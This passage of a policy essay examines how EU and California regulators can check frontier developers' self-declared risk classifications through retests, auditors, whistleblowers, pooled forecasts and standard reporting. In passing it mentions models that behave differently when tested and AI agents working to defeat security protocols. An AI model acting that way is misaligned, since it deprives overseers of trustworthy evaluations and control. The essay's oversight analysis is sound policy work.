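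### What the AI Office can now demand

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents (Article 91), run its own evaluations (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes these powers and adds that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers.

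The AI Office's first requests in August were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about the duties that apply only to them. The requests showed that the AI Office expected every provider to have already checked whether it met the criteria for systemic risk, and to have its documentation ready. That should make it harder for a firm to say later that it never considered the question.

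The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers may matter more here than in most areas of regulation, because an employee can know why a company discarded a test run, which no one could learn by comparing published scores.

These powers could turn a flag into something much stronger. Take the declaration with a 44% chance of being strategic. The AI Office demands the developer's scoring rules under Article 91, then retests the model with those rules under Article 92. Suppose a strategic firm would show a large gap 80% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time:

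| Result of the retest | Probability that the declaration is strategic |
|---|---|
| Not yet done | 44% |
| No large gap | 14% |
| Large gap | 93% |

Even 93% does not rule out an honest mistake, such as a fault in the developer's testing software. To establish a motive, the AI Office would need records of what the developer knew: the runs it left out, the drafts of its threshold, and the dates when staff learned the scores. A firm that supplies incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined for that alone, so a request gives the developer an added reason not to repeat a false declaration.

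Testing from outside may still not be enough for models that behave differently in tests or that a company uses only internally. The European AI Office has circulated a survey for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. At present, the depth of access often depends on the developer. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedded outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a regulator cannot build an audit programme on access that a company is free to refuse.

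### California's verifiers

California began with less power to check what developers tell it. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended "trust but verify", but SB 53 mostly relied on trust. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

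On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws meant to create a profession of verifiers. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations that can assess AI models and systems, while AB 1405 sets standards for the independence, transparency and integrity of AI auditors (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit". Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The public will also be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, according to the bill digest published by the news organization CalMatters.

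Neither law requires developers to hire anyone. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments to SB 813 on 24 August that made this explicit. The amendments also removed a proposed state commission on AI standards and instructions for the state to write minimum safety standards. BSA still thought the framework was premature, and objected more broadly that California would have its own auditing regime before national and international standards were finished. OpenAI supported both laws.

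If verification is voluntary, the firms that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass. A researcher who compares verified developers would then see a sample that looks better than developers as a whole, as with New York City's published bias audits.

Verifiers also need paying clients, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes them as auditing systems on behalf of the companies that create them. California's independence standards address part of this conflict of interest, but only random assignment and central payment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would stop a developer from choosing an auditor it expects to be lenient.

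*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed advice on putting SB 53 into practice. It was published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Acting too early can lock in bad rules, while waiting for evidence can leave the public exposed, and the report presents the law as a way out of this dilemma. It therefore recommends that the state use disclosures to gather evidence and that public bodies check the industry's claims about risks and safeguards.

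The report's summary highlights early choices for California, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The first two directly affect self-classification, because a clearer rule on coverage leaves less room for honest disagreement about who is a frontier developer, and a more detailed framework gives an outsider something to test. The report also calls for a stronger evaluation system and for companies to give the government enough information about serious incidents. If a model does something that its declared level implies it can't do, the incident can expose a wrong declaration, as road tests exposed Volkswagen.

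This advice may carry some weight because one of the writers now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries. Another has joined Anthropic and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, so some of the people behind the report have ties to the industry.

### State-set standards

Newsom has since proposed going much further. In September, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI to create bioweapons and cases of AI agents working to defeat security protocols. Under that order, a state agency consulted four outside experts and produced recommendations. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set them out on 18 November. The state, rather than the companies, would write baseline standards for all AI companies.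 Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These recommendations would restore, in a stronger form, the state standards that legislators had removed from SB 813 in August. They would also change the problem of self-classification, because a developer could no longer raise its own threshold after seeing a score if the state wrote the standard. A firm would also gain less by declaring itself below a line, since it would still have to meet the baseline. But that baseline would have to be light enough for small companies, so the strictest duties would probably still start at a threshold that somebody has to apply.

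These are still recommendations, not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Making declarations comparable

Much of the work in this field goes into finding out whether two developers' declarations mean the same thing. Three kinds of proposal would reduce that work.

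**A regulator's list of judgement calls.** Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's development where a developer has to make a choice that science alone cannot settle. Providers would state what they chose at each point and why, but the list would not tell them what to choose. One example is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as successes, which is a choice about which kind of error to prefer, even though it looks like a technical method. Other examples concern when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive evaluation.

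With such a list, the AI Office could see which choices are common and which developers are consistent outliers. The list would disclose the honest reading (b) in the earlier model of a declaration, but it would not by itself distinguish that reading from a convenient one, because a firm can write a respectable justification for a choice it made to stay below a threshold. The list would be far more useful if providers had to file their choices before they knew the results, as clinical researchers are supposed to do.

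**Pooled forecasts.** The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to estimate when they will develop a model above the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. It allows them to draw on forecasts made with other providers. A regulator could collect these estimates from each developer separately, publish the median, and later compare that median with the declarations.

Suppose a developer gives each of its next five models a 70% chance of reaching a tier, then declares all five below it. If the forecasts were honest and the outcomes independent, this would happen only 0.24% of the time. The outcomes are not independent, since one disappointing training method can hold back all five models, but if that happened, the developer should be able to show it. A developer could also understate its forecasts to match its declarations. Its forecasts would then look too pessimistic compared with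 the pool, unless the other developers were doing the same.

Developers could keep using their own tests but report the results in a standard form. The form would list the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use, the refusals, the scoring rule, and the date the developer set the cut-off.

The number of attempts alone can make identical models look very different. If a model solves a type of task 30% of the time, a developer that allows one attempt will report 30%. One that allows ten and counts any success will report 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, if the attempts are independent. Researchers who had the results of each attempt could calculate both figures for both firms. Giving them these results is the easiest of the three proposals to defend, because it requires no agreement about which method is best.

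### Cost, trade secrets and weak common standards

Deep checks are slow and expensive. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its final report, and that covered only biology. Twelve audits of that length, one after another, would take one team about seven months. A standard form costs less, since a developer should already have most of the information, but a small company may not have the staff to maintain it. Regulators could require the full form only for models near or above a threshold, though each developer would then decide whether its model is near the threshold.

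Trade secrets are a harder problem. A test log can reveal how a company elicits its models' best performance, and a forecast can reveal when it plans to release one. Detailed biological tests may also help people who want to misuse them. Giving the full record to a regulator and a summary to the public solves part of the problem, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator, as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic have to trust METR. Joint forecasts among competitors could also raise questions under competition law, which is another reason for a public body to collect them.

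A common standard may also turn out to be weak. Suppose most developers set their cut-off at the experts' 80th percentile, and one sets it at the 95th and hears no objection. The higher cut-off makes it easier to declare "below", so the others have a reason to follow. A public list of everyone's choices would show them which lenient option a competitor had already used without trouble. After a few years, the declarations might all be comparable but too low.

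Newsom has asked Washington to treat California's framework as a floor and not a ceiling, but companies often do only the legal minimum. BSA's objection to early standards also has some merit, because a test that is demanding in 2027 may be trivial a year later, and a government may take longer than that to replace it.

Regulators can limit this risk by standardizing what developers report before they standardize what counts as passing. If each developer submits the results of individual attempts, the regulator can recalculate every score under the strictest rule that any developer uses. A developer can still switch to a more lenient rule, but it cannot hide which of its models would have crossed the threshold under a competitor's rule.
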